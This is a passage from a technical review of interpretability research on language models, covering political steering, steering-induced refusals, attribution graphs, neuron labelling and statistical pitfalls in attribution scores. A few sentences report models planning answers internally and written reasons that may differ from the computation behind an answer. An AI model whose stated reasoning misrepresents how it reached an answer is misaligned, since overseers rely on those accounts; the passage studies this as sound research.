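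In the first task, the model labeled each of 240 policy statements as liberal or conservative. Steering Llama 2 left made it label more statements conservative, and steering it right made it label more of them liberal, as if it judged each statement relative to its own new position. The correlation between steering strength and the average label was between −0.72 and −0.99, depending on the number of heads. Qwen mostly followed the same pattern. In Llama 3.1, the correlation was positive (0.43 to 0.94) for four of the five numbers of heads, meaning that steering it left made it label more statements liberal, but with 32 heads the correlation was −0.55. Each correlation comes from only seven steering strengths and measures how regular the effect was, not how large. Even so, the same intervention can evidently have opposite effects in two models, or in one model with a different number of heads.

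In the second task, the model took on a liberal or conservative persona and chose between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. The liberal persona chose Biden almost regardless of steering. With the conservative persona, steering Llama 3.1 to the right increased votes for Trump, as expected, but steering Llama 2 to the right increased votes for Biden. In a later thesis, Zhang suggests several explanations. Vote choice may depend on information about the candidates that lies outside the left-right direction. The persona instruction may fix the model's state so firmly that steering adds little. Training on human feedback may have made some political answers hard to produce. A simpler explanation for the liberal persona is that it already chose Biden nearly every time, so it couldn't move further in that direction.

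The third task, which Zhang tested only in Llama 2, was to rewrite the 240 statements neutrally. Without steering, the model rewrote a statement on transgender rights to mention a balance between privacy and inclusion. It added "systemic oppression and discrimination" when steered left, and put more weight on individuals' privacy but became incoherent when steered right. GPT-5's ratings of all the rewrites shifted in the direction of the steering.

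A minimum-wage experiment therefore has to record the model's answer to the minimum-wage question itself. A direction that changes how the model labels other people's statements might leave its own choice between Yes and No unchanged or move it the wrong way. Directions for narrower subjects may have more predictable effects. Hu and colleagues used separate economic, diplomatic, civil and social directions to produce responses with the intended political leaning.

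### When the intervention produces a refusal

An intervention can also make the model refuse to answer. Kabir (2025), in *When Models Refuse*, steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-IT towards conservative answers on 126 political prompts. Gemma gave more conservative answers and rarely refused, while the main effect on Llama was more refusals. When Kabir steered in both directions at different layers, Gemma's probability of a liberal answer ranged from nearly 100% down to 45%, and Llama's only from 96% to 80%.

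Kabir argues that a model may refuse because it lacks the internal concepts to argue from the requested perspective, rather than because of a safety rule. As evidence, Kabir counted sparse features and found that an average statement activated 7.3 times as many in Gemma as in Llama. Kabir calls these political features, but counted every feature that was active on a political statement, whatever it represented. The number of active features also depends on how developers trained each sparse autoencoder. Both autoencoders had about 131,000 features, which makes the comparison fairer but doesn't remove this problem.

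The ablation experiment is more direct. Kabir set 71 of Gemma's most politically relevant features to zero, and refusals rose sharply on most topics. This supports the proposed explanation, since removing information led to refusals in a model that had rarely refused before. But Kabir notes that the ablated model sometimes failed to follow instructions, so the intervention may have damaged more than its political knowledge. Most of the 71 features also barely affected the output when Kabir tested them individually on a neutral phrase, so a few of them may account for the result. Ablating 71 equally active features with no connection to politics would show how many of the refusals come from general damage.

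The logit difference compares only Yes with No, so it could stay at +2.4 even if a refusal became the most likely response. Recording the combined probability of Yes and No as well would reveal the change.

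## Case studies that trace and label the steps of one answer

In a case study, researchers start from a single answer and try to reconstruct the steps that led to it. They trace the components that contributed to the answer, group those that seem to have the same function, and label each group. They then steer each group to check whether the answer changes as the label suggests. The experiments in the previous section started instead from a hypothesis, for example that certain heads carry the user's opinion, and tested the components that fit it.

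Most of the evidence comes from questions about capital cities, because we can say in advance which steps a correct answer needs.

### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Unless it has memorised the answer to this exact question, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. As described earlier, RelP gave 257 high-scoring neurons, and the researchers hand-picked 23 that had meaningful descriptions. The descriptions came from Transluce's automatic system, in which a language model writes 20 candidates for each neuron. The system keeps the one that best helps another model predict when the neuron fires.

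The 23 neurons fell into six groups:

| Group | Neurons | Layers (numbered 0 to 31) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dallas | 2 | 0 and 5 |
| State | 6 | 0 to 21 |
| Capital | 6 | 3 to 20 |
| Texas | 2 | 6 and 21 |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17 to 23 |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30 and 31 |

The neuron groups appear in the expected order, with Dallas in the early layers and Austin in the final ones. But the labels don't fit every neuron well. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas, while the description of one "say Austin" neuron is about words ending in "un". Each label describes the role a group seems to play on this prompt, which may be only a small part of what its neurons do in general.

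Arora and colleagues tested the labels by multiplying the activations of all the neurons in a group by a number α and running the model again. Setting α to 1 changes nothing, 0 switches the group off, and a negative value reverses its effect. For each group, they report the result for one value of α between −4 and 4. The scaling changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", and the new answers fitted the labels. For instance, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state.

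That last result is more informative than a flipped Yes or No. The experiments with irrelevant concepts showed that a large enough disturbance can change almost any answer, but there is no obvious reason why a random one would replace Austin with another capital. The "state" group is harder to interpret. Its label could be wrong, or some of the 234 neurons left out of the diagram could perform the same function when the group is suppressed.

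The researchers then tested neuron 8079 in layer 23 on all 50 questions in their dataset. This neuron belongs to the "say a capital" group, and its description refers to the word "is" in sentences about state capitals. They varied α from 0 to 2 and recorded the probabilities of the capital, the state and the city in the question. On most of the questions, steering this neuron alone changed the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from Austin to Texas. This supports the two-step account, since the model evidently has the state available as an answer and needs a further step to turn it into a capital.

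Arora and colleagues find it striking that their six groups match those in an earlier Anthropic study of a different model. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because they knew the earlier groups when they selected and sorted the 23 neurons. This problem affects the steering results less, because the researchers couldn't choose what the model would answer.

### Attribution graphs over sparse features

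In the earlier study, Lindsey and colleagues examined Claude 3.5 Haiku using sparse features instead of neurons, because they considered single neurons too hard to interpret. They trained an auxiliary network, a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, to reproduce the output of the model's MLP layers. Only a few features are active on any one prompt, and many of them respond to a recognisable concept.

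The transcoder doesn't reproduce the model exactly, so for each prompt the researchers add "error nodes" that make up the difference and copy the attention weights from the original run. This lets them calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one and to the answer. The result is an attribution graph, with features as nodes and contributions as arrows. They remove the weak nodes and arrows, then group the remaining features by hand into "supernodes."

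An attribution graph describes the substitute network, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the real model. They chose the groups and labels before seeing the results, so they could not adjust a label to fit. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features and those for saying Austin, but hardly affected "say a capital". Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. These measurements test the arrows between the groups as well as the labels. They are the more persuasive part of the study because a group can affect the answer by a different route from the one in the diagram.

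But the method guarantees part of this agreement, because it holds activations at fixed values up to a chosen layer, and before that layer the direct effects have to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in the model's actual output, such as its answer of "Sacramento" when they replaced Texas with California. Swaps that inserted something other than a US state needed a stronger intervention. The graph also contains a shortcut alongside the two-step route, so even in this simple case the model doesn't rely on a single line of reasoning.

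The researchers say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are the successes. They judged for themselves what counted as satisfying, and many of the prompts had a structure that made a clear result likely. The share could well be lower for policy questions.

Both studies hold attention fixed, so like RelP they can't explain why a head attends to the tokens it does. One study uses sparse features as its units and the other uses neurons. Sparse features may be easier to label, but the error nodes that come with them have no interpretation. Neurons are parts of the model itself, so they need no error nodes, but each neuron may have several functions.

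### Automatic grouping and labelling

Annotating one attribution graph takes a researcher one to two hours, according to *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026). At that rate, annotating one graph for each of 300 policy questions would take 300 to 600 hours. Grouping a graph's nodes by hand also gives researchers a lot of freedom to find the explanation they expect.

*ADAG*, by Arora and colleagues, automates the work after tracing. It describes each neuron with two lists of numbers: how much each word of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation, and how much the neuron contributed to each of the likeliest next words. For every pair of neurons, it measures the similarity of the input lists, A, and of the output lists, C. Both measures run from −1 to 1, and ADAG sets negative values to zero before combining them:

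similarity = 2AC / (A + C)

Suppose two neurons both respond to "wage" and "raise", so A = 0.9, but one favours Yes and the other No, so C = −0.8. ADAG sets C to zero, so their similarity is zero and they will probably end up in different groups. An ordinary average of 0.9 and 0 would give 0.45, which could put them in the same group. Steering that group might do nothing, because the effects of its two halves would cancel.

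A clustering algorithm then sorts the neurons by these similarities. On the capitals questions, 0.1% of the neuron pairs within ADAG's 16 groups had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 14.4% for a standard clustering method. But the groups are not sharply separated. ADAG scored 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64, on a scale from −1 to 1 where values near 0 mean that a typical neuron is about as similar to a neighbouring group as to its own. The researchers choose the number of groups, so they partly decide how many steps the resulting story has.

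ADAG's language models write several descriptions of each group's inputs and outputs. Another model reads each description and predicts the numbers it is meant to summarise, and ADAG keeps the description with the highest correlation between predicted and actual numbers. The table compares these correlations with those for human-written labels:

| Group | Inputs, human | Inputs, automatic | Outputs, human | Outputs, automatic |
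| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dallas | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Texas | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Say a capital | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Say Austin | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Average of eight groups | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The automatic descriptions are as good as the human ones for inputs and better for outputs. The comparison somewhat favours the automatic descriptions, because ADAG picks the best of several candidates using the same score the table reports. Arora and colleagues also used the system on a case without a known answer, a prompt that gets Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give harmful medical advice. They found steerable groups of neurons responsible for the behaviour.

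Patel and colleagues used a simpler method. They gave GPT-5 mini the descriptions of individual features and asked it to group the features. It received the 50 most influential features first, assigned the rest in batches, and then merged or dropped groups. This costs about five cents for a small graph. They used the method on 100 questions about capitals, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. GPT-5 mini formed a group for the intermediate step in 97 cases. In two of the other three, the relevant features were in the graph but GPT-5 mini had not grouped them.

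GPT-5 mini is also given the prompt and the traced model's most likely answers. It can surely identify Texas as the intermediate step from the mention of Dallas, so the score of 97 out of 100 partly measures how well it matches feature descriptions to a step it could already predict. The steering test is a useful check on this. Switching the intermediate group off lowered the probability of the correct capital, and doubling the group's activations raised it, including on questions the traced model had got wrong.

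When the researchers ran the same procedure on arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to show the structure that earlier work had found. They also annotated 1,000 graphs of sentences from Wikipedia, had a language model pick the ten most interesting, and found two of those worth presenting. In one, separate groups for several award categories were active at once as the model completed a sentence about an Academy Award. A policy question might also activate both groups that favour Yes and groups that favour No.

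An automatic annotator that has learned the usual arguments about the minimum wage could easily label a group "job losses" in a minimum-wage graph, even if the neurons in that group don't support the label. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that several interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even for neural networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Running the annotator on such a network, or on groups of shuffled neurons, would show how much of a plausible story comes from the annotator. Patel and colleagues ran the second test. A judge model picked the description that belonged to a group from ten options, and was right 22% of the time for random groups, 67% for groups made by people and 83% for automatic groups built from the 100 most influential features.

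### Does a neuron have one meaning?

Explaining an answer through labeled steps works only if the labels are accurate, and researchers have long disagreed about whether single neurons can be labeled accurately. The standard example of the problem is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so unrelated concepts have to share neurons. Turner, Wu and Batson restated this view in August 2026 in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, writing that each neuron contributes to several features of the computation and that its contribution depends on the context.

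In October, Cammarata argued the opposite in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and attributes the famous mixed neurons mostly to fixable problems with early image models and the tools for studying them. Two more detailed studies followed in November.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. A neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fires on a question about a password-cracking tool and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool is John the Ripper and the author is John, and in both cases the neuron adds "John". Its inputs alone make it look like a mixture of unrelated topics, and its automatic description doesn't mention the name. The neuron adds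 "John" when its activation is negative, so the sign matters here too.

The researchers used the J-lens from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, to read what a neuron adds. The J-lens is built from Jacobians, which are tables of gradients that show how each entry of one vector responds to a small change in each entry of an earlier one. It averages these tables over many positions in a text and uses the average to translate a vector inside the model into the words it makes more likely later on. Some positions have very noisy gradients that corrupt the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the J-lens mainly by leaving those positions out.

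Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the meaning stayed roughly the same in most of those layers. Changing a fact in the model's answers usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons were generally related to the fact.

The 1% figure measures what neurons add on a single occasion, so the other 99% may still have more than one meaning. A neuron could add something about wages on one prompt and something about football on another, but never both at once. The finding is therefore useful for case studies, which explain one answer, but less so for anyone who wants to reuse a label on a different prompt. A lens that translates vectors into words might also miss contributions that no word describes, such as an instruction to compare two things.

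The other study is *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay. It covers Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with many sets of neurons, called experts, of which only a few process each token. The researchers set the weakest 92.2% of expert activations to zero on every run, which raised the model's loss (average prediction error) by only 2.9%. They then traced what drives each neuron and what its output affects, and sorted its strong activations into "modes", or functions. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others.

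AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Using these descriptions, a judge model could distinguish passages where a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This is impressive, but the test is easier than it sounds. If a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 1,000 and the judge is right 95% of the time on both kinds of passage, the judge would pick out about 51 passages, and at most one of them would be right. Policy labels also have to distinguish between similar texts, such as an argument about lost jobs and an argument about lost working hours, and a comparison with random text doesn't test that.

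*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) criticizes the sparsity result. It measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to stay within the same 2.9% rise. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Goodfire had also left out the one expert that processes every token. With that expert included, the same rule keeps about 18% of the model's active neurons, not 7.8%.

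These counts cover everything the model needs to predict ordinary text, and a single answer may depend on far fewer neurons. It could also depend on more, because a small rise in average loss doesn't guarantee that a particular answer stays the same. If Yes leads No by only 0.1, for example, many weak activations together could decide the answer.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports how useful neuron labels are in practice. Neurons chosen by their descriptions and outputs steered models about as well as trained methods did. These neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually worse than trained classifiers. The results are roughly what one would expect if the labels are informative but incomplete.

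### Attention heads on narrow and broad data

Attention heads are harder to label than neurons. One mechanism determines which tokens a head attends to and another determines what it copies from them, and both depend on the whole preceding text. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for viewing a head's behaviour over a wide range of texts and applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They conclude that a head's behaviour across these texts rarely matches what a narrow task suggests.

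Earlier researchers had already found attention heads with more than one behaviour. One head seemed to specialise in continuing sequences, such as Monday to Tuesday, until they examined it on general text and found that it also copied words, made comparisons and produced acronyms. Another copied the answer in multiple-choice questions but also enumerated the items of a list. Luger and colleagues add a head they had previously described as tracking the width of a line of text, which turned out to have several distinct behaviours.

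A head can still be interpretable despite this mismatch. The heads that select the answer to a multiple-choice question use the same selection mechanism in many other kinds of text, so their original label was accurate for the task but too narrow. Similarly, a "minimum wage head" found on ten policy questions could turn out to work in both political text and recipes, selecting whichever option the writer has just endorsed.

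Labeling heads therefore requires more caution than labeling neurons. The recent evidence supports interpreting a neuron's contribution on the prompt at hand, provided that the label takes the neuron's output into account. A head label based on a narrow set of prompts should describe only what the head does on those prompts, at least until someone has examined the head on broader text.

### Candidate steps for the minimum-wage question

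Even with perfect labels, the capitals method doesn't transfer directly to policy questions, because nobody knows which steps to expect and a yes/no answer makes the steering test much less demanding. Swapping Texas for California has to make the model answer "Sacramento", one of fifty state capitals, whereas suppressing a "job losses" group only has to change the answer from No to Yes, the one alternative.

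A pattern of changes across several questions can make up for this. The following steps are hypothetical, and no study has shown that a model uses them:

| Candidate step | Test | Result that would support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying the proposal | Replace the group's activations on "raise" with those from "lower" | The score moves towards the one for "lower", and the model describes the proposal as a cut |
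| Considering workers' pay | Suppress the group | "Raise" loses support and "lower" gains it |
| Considering employment | Suppress the group | "Raise" gains support and "lower" loses it |
| Recognising which party favours the proposal | Suppress the group | Scores move on partisan proposals whatever their economic effects, and stay put on non-partisan ones |

If expected job losses make the model more likely to answer No to a higher minimum wage, suppressing the employment group should make Yes more likely. It should also make Yes more likely for a higher payroll tax, and less likely for a subsidy to firms that hire new workers. Suppressing a group that only promotes the word "No" would make Yes more likely in all three cases. If a researcher writes down the expected direction for six questions in advance, a group with random effects would have a 1 in 64 chance of matching all six. The researcher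 first has to ask the model how each policy affects jobs, because the predictions depend on its answers. If it answers that a higher minimum wage eliminates no jobs, the expected effect on that question disappears.

Researchers can also build a known step into the prompt. For example, a prompt could say that the Hale Commission proposed a higher minimum wage and the Reed Commission a lower one, then ask whether the government should adopt the Hale Commission's proposal. To answer, the model has to identify that proposal as a higher minimum wage. Replacing the representation of Hale with that of Reed should then produce the answer the model gives about a lower minimum wage. This would validate the tracing method on political text, but only for the step from the commission to the proposal. The more interesting step, from the proposal to the answer "Yes", would still have no known intermediate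 result to check against.

Suppose all these tests succeed, and the pay group contributes +3.0 to the answer and the employment group −0.6, for a total of +2.4. Two word associations, one between "minimum wage" and approving phrases and one between "minimum wage" and "job losses", could produce the same sum without the model weighing higher pay against lost jobs. For "weighing" to mean more than addition, the employment group's contribution should respond to evidence. It should be more negative if the prompt puts the job losses from a rise at 500,000 than if it puts them at 500, and closer to zero if the prompt describes the estimate as unreliable.

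### From one word to a written argument

People usually ask a chatbot for its reasons rather than a single word. Attribution explains one number at a time, and a written argument has no obvious number to explain.

One choice is the probability of the whole text, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

log P(text) = Σ log P(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

A researcher could subtract the value for an argument against the minimum wage from the value for an argument in favour, but most of the difference may have nothing to do with the minimum wage. If each text has 200 tokens and a slightly more natural style raises the value of one by 0.05 per token, style alone contributes 10 to the difference, about four times the +2.4 in the original example.

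A better choice may be the point where the argument takes a side. After "On balance, the government should", the researcher can compare "raise" with "not" and trace that difference as before. The trace explains only one word in one argument, and another sample from the same prompt may never contain that phrase.

To cover everything the model might write, the researcher can sample many arguments, score each one as +1 if it favours a higher minimum wage and −1 if it opposes it, and explain the average. Gradients still work, because of a standard identity:

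gradient of the average score = average of [(score − average score) × gradient of log P(text)]

Each sampled text needs one backward pass. A component's score is positive if it makes favourable texts more likely and negative if it makes unfavourable texts more likely. Differences in style tend to cancel out over many samples.

Detecting a small effect can take many arguments. Suppose 70% of the model's arguments favour a higher minimum wage, and ablating a group of neurons reduces this to 65%. To distinguish the two figures at the usual level of confidence, the researcher needs about 700 arguments with the group intact and 700 with it ablated. At 300 tokens each, that is 420,000 tokens to test one group on one question. If another language model scores the arguments, its errors also become part of the result.

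When the model writes out its reasoning before answering Yes or No, that reasoning becomes part of the text it reads, so the researcher can trace the final answer back through it in a single backward pass. For Llama 3.1 8B and 300 tokens of reasoning, this covers almost 138 million neuron activations. Because the written words are fixed during this pass, it can show that the answer depended on the sentence about lost jobs, but not why the model wrote that sentence. To explain that, the researcher has to trace the sentence separately, starting from a word where the model could have taken the argument in another direction.

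The reasons in the text may also differ from the computation that produced the answer. If the model writes Yes before its explanation, the explanation can't have caused the answer. If the reasoning comes first, the model may still have reached its conclusion before writing it out. Lindsey and colleagues found something like this in poems. Before Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the second line of a couplet, features for "rabbit" were already active, and the model used them to compose a line that ended in that word. Changing these features affected the ending only when the researchers changed them at the line break before the second line. They found such planning in about half of the poems they examined. Gurnee and colleagues report that the J-lens also reveals internal reasoning that doesn't appear in a model's output.

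An argument about the minimum wage could lead up to a conclusion in the same way. A simple check is to ask the model for a one-word answer before it has written anything and compare that with its answer at the end. A more demanding test is to replace a reason in the text with its opposite, for example "this would cost many jobs" with "this would cost hardly any jobs", and see whether the final answer changes.

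The deference pair shows why a reason that passes this test can still mislead. Suppose the model writes about workers' earnings when the user supports a higher minimum wage and about lost jobs when the user opposes it. The researcher combines each opinion with each text and measures Yes minus No at the end (the numbers are invented):

| | Text about earnings | Text about lost jobs |
| --- | --- | --- |
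| User supports a higher minimum wage | +3.0 | −1.0 |
| User opposes it | +2.0 | −2.0 |

Changing the text moves the answer by 4.0, and changing the user's opinion but keeping the text the same moves it by 1.0, so the written reasons do affect the answer. But the user's opinion also determined which reasons the model wrote. The opinion therefore accounts for the whole difference of 5.0 between +3.0 and −2.0, although neither text mentions it.

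## Testing whether attribution scores predict behaviour

In the case studies, researchers checked a few labelled groups by steering them. A full attribution produces hundreds of thousands of scores, too many to check one by one, so researchers often use a correlation to summarise how well the scores fit the model's behaviour. At least four correlations match that description, and they support different conclusions.

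| What the researcher correlates | One data point | What a high correlation supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scores and exact patching effects | A component | The scores are good estimates of what patching each component alone would do |
| Summed scores and the logit difference | A prompt | Often nothing, because many methods guarantee it |
| Scores on one prompt and scores on another | A component | The method credits similar components on both prompts |
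| Scores and the position the model takes in free text | A prompt | The components behind the one-word answer may also matter for longer answers |

Only the comparison with exact patching tests the scores against interventions. RelP's scores for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large had a correlation of 0.956 with exact patching. Such a result may not carry over to another model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared attribution patching with activation patching in two models that control robots, and the correlation was 0.95 in one and 0.09 in the other.

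When scores on two prompts correlate, the cause may be components that are busy on every prompt, such as the 12 always-active neurons that Arora and colleagues excluded by hand. Suppose the scores for two wordings of the minimum-wage question correlate at 0.80. If the scores for the minimum-wage question and for "Is Paris in France?" correlate at 0.75, very little of that 0.80 has to do with policy. (These numbers are invented, as are the others for the minimum-wage question in this section.)

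The scores are least directly linked to free text, because they explain only one word. In *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) checked a similar link for "us-versus-them" bias, a model's tendency to continue sentences about "we" more positively than sentences about "they". They measured the bias from next-word probabilities, then had four models write 30-token continuations for 75 pairs of prompts. In all four models, the "we" texts were more positive on average. This supports the next-word measure as a summary of each model, but it doesn't show that the prompts with the largest next-word bias also produced the most biased texts.

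### Totals that match by construction

If an attribution method has conservation, its scores add up to the output even when the individual scores are inaccurate. For example, a method could divide the logit difference equally among all 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. If the difference is +2.4, every neuron gets about +0.000005, and if it is −1.6, every neuron gets about −0.000003. The total equals the logit difference on every prompt, so their correlation is exactly 1, but the scores contain no information about which neurons matter.

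Direct logit attribution has the same guarantee when the researcher includes every term, and the guarantee would hold even in a model with random weights. A correlation of 0.99 between the total score and the output is therefore a good check for programming errors, but it isn't evidence for the explanation. With a contrast pair, RelP's scores only approximate the gap between the two answers, so the correlation measures how well the approximation works in total, though errors on individual neurons can still cancel out.

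The same circularity can be less obvious. Prama and colleagues scored the connections between components with attribution patching, removed the highest-scoring ones, and plotted how far the total attribution score fell. In Llama-3 8B, the score fell by at least 90% within the first 5% of connections, which they take as evidence that a small part of the model produces the bias. Such a curve mainly shows how unevenly the scores are distributed. When they patched the top 5% of connections, the bias measured in the model's output fell by only 35%.

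If attribution is conserved, the total equals the logit difference, so its correlation with the position the model takes in free text is just the correlation between the one-word answer and the written one. The total therefore adds no information beyond the logit difference. A selected group of neurons adds information only if it predicts the written position better than the logit difference does.

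### What the correlation of a subset means

Suppose a researcher adds up the scores of only 1,000 neurons. Let S be their sum on a given prompt and R the sum of everything else, so the logit difference is S + R. S alone no longer has to match the output. Its correlation with the output across prompts is

r = [Var(S) + Cov(S, R)] / [SD(S) × SD(S + R)]

where Var is the variance, Cov the covariance and SD the standard deviation. Some of this correlation is still automatic, because S is part of the output. If S and R are unrelated, r is the square root of the subset's share of the variance. A subset that supplies a quarter of the variance would therefore have a correlation of 0.5 with the output, even if it had no relationship to anything else in the model.

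The automatic part can be much larger if neurons' scores tend to rise and fall together, for instance because many neurons amplify whatever answer the model is about to give. If all n neurons have equally variable scores and the average correlation between two of them is c, a random sample of k neurons has a correlation with the total of about

r = √{k[1 + (n − 1)c] / (n[1 + (k − 1)c])}

For 1,000 of Llama's neurons, this gives a correlation of 0.05 if c is 0, but 0.95 if c is only 0.01. In the second case, the high correlation is weak evidence that the researcher has found the right neurons, because almost any 1,000 would give a similar correlation.

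The subset's correlation therefore needs to be compared with that of random subsets of the same size. A better test is to ablate the subset on each prompt and correlate S with the measured change in the logit difference. Conservation doesn't guarantee that the two will correlate, because other components can respond to the ablation.

### Small samples and reworded prompts

Suppose the researcher finds a correlation of 0.6 between the subset's total and the logit difference across 10 prompts. To calculate a confidence interval, the standard method first converts r into a quantity that is approximately normally distributed:

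z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)], with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3)

where n is now the number of prompts. Here z is 0.693 and the standard error is 0.378, so the 95% interval for z runs from −0.048 to 1.434. Converting back gives an interval for the correlation of −0.05 to 0.89, which includes both no relationship and a very strong one.

| Prompts | 95% interval for r = 0.6 |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | −0.05 to 0.89 |
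| 40 | 0.35 to 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.46 to 0.71 |

Even a perfect correlation can be weak evidence when the sample is tiny. Prama and colleagues ranked their four models by bias and got exactly the reverse of the ranking on two standard bias benchmarks. Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, so a perfect match or reversal would occur by chance one time in twelve. The researchers treat the result as descriptive.

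The intervals in the table also assume that the prompts are independent, which rewordings are not. Suppose five of the ten prompts are wordings of "raise" with scores near +2.4, and five are wordings of "lower" with scores near −1.6. The ten prompts then effectively provide one comparison, between "raise" and "lower". Any neuron that is consistently more active on "raise" will have a correlation close to 1 with the answer, even if it only detects the spelling of the word.

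More questions help, but less than the number of prompts suggests. If ten policy questions have ten wordings each, and both the neurons' total and the model's answer correlate at 0.8 between two wordings of the same question, the 100 prompts carry roughly as much information as 15 independent ones. The interval for r = 0.6 is then about 0.12 to 0.85. Resampling whole questions, with all their wordings, gives a more accurate interval than resampling prompts.

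Tests of attribution methods have this problem too. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with exact patching on 100 prompt pairs, but built all of them from three templates, such as "After Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", that differ only in the opening word. The high correlations they found are good evidence that RelP approximates exact patching on that sentence pattern, but weaker evidence that it does so on a policy question.

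### A few very large scores

Most attribution scores are close to zero and a few are very large, so the usual linear correlation depends mainly on the large ones. A rank correlation gives all components equal weight. Suppose one component out of 1,000 has a true effect of 1.0, and the other 999 have effects with a standard deviation of 0.01:

| Scores | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
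| Correct for the large component, random for the rest | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| Zero for the large component, correct for the rest | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The scores in the top row would identify the component that matters despite a rank correlation of zero, whereas those in the bottom row would miss it despite a nearly perfect one. Reporting both correlations, and how many of the components that actually matter most score near the top, would distinguish these cases.

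Real results also show that attribution scores can rank components well but estimate their effects badly. Zhang and Wang measured Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Attribution patching did best on factual recall in Gemma-2-2B, where its correlation of 0.72 means that about 86% of the pairs were in the right order. But its estimates for the five most important components on that task were off by an average of 52% of the range of true effects.

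Zhang and colleagues found that four components in GPT-2 accounted for 80% of attribution patching's total error. Its errors on these components tended to go in the same direction on new prompts, so averaging over more prompts would not remove them.

### Choosing and testing on the same prompts

Searching for neurons that correlate with the answer makes small samples much more misleading. Suppose every neuron's scores were normally distributed and unrelated to the answers. On 10 independent prompts, about 3.3% of neurons would still reach a correlation of 0.6 by chance. In Llama 3.1 8B, that is about 15,000 neurons, and the highest correlation would typically be about 0.97. Testing these neurons on the same 10 prompts would appear to confirm all of them.

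Neuroscience had a well-known version of this problem. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. Some brain regions seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because the analysis tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

Méloux and colleagues took the title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* from this experiment. They note that correcting for multiple tests removes only the simplest false explanations that random networks produce. In other cases, the effect is large compared with guessing but no larger than in a random network.

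They showed this with BERT, an older language model, by training probes on it and on 100 copies with random weights. The probes had to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The trained model's probe did far better than guessing at every layer, but a statistical test could not distinguish its results from those of the random copies at any layer. For grammatical categories such as noun and verb, the test found a difference only in the middle layers.

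A probe can classify reviews accurately from a random network's activations because the network's layers preserve much of the information in the words. The probe can learn that whatever vector stands for "wonderful" goes with positive reviews, even if the network has learned nothing. Its accuracy therefore isn't evidence of anything the model learned to compute.

Attribution has the same weakness. In a copy of Llama with random weights, "raise" and "lower" still produce different activations and slightly different logits. RelP would still give every neuron a score, and the researcher could still list the top 200. To test whether the trained model's circuit is any better, the researcher can run the whole procedure on several random copies and calculate

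p = (1 + number of copies that do at least as well) / (1 + number of copies)

With 20 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. If three of the copies do at least as well as the trained model, p is 4/21, or about 0.19.

Méloux and colleagues consider this an easy test to pass, since a trained model differs from a random one in many ways unrelated to the explanation. They want researchers to name the specific alternative each control rules out. For example, keeping the trained word vectors and randomising the later layers tests whether those layers contribute anything beyond the word vectors. They also want explanations to include a measure of uncertainty, except in exploratory work meant only to generate hypotheses.

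### When several circuits fit equally well

More data doesn't always show which circuit is right. Méloux and colleagues describe a toy model whose input X is 0 or 1. Units A and B each copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces the output perfectly, as does one with only B. The two circuits are the same size, so preferring the smaller one doesn't help.

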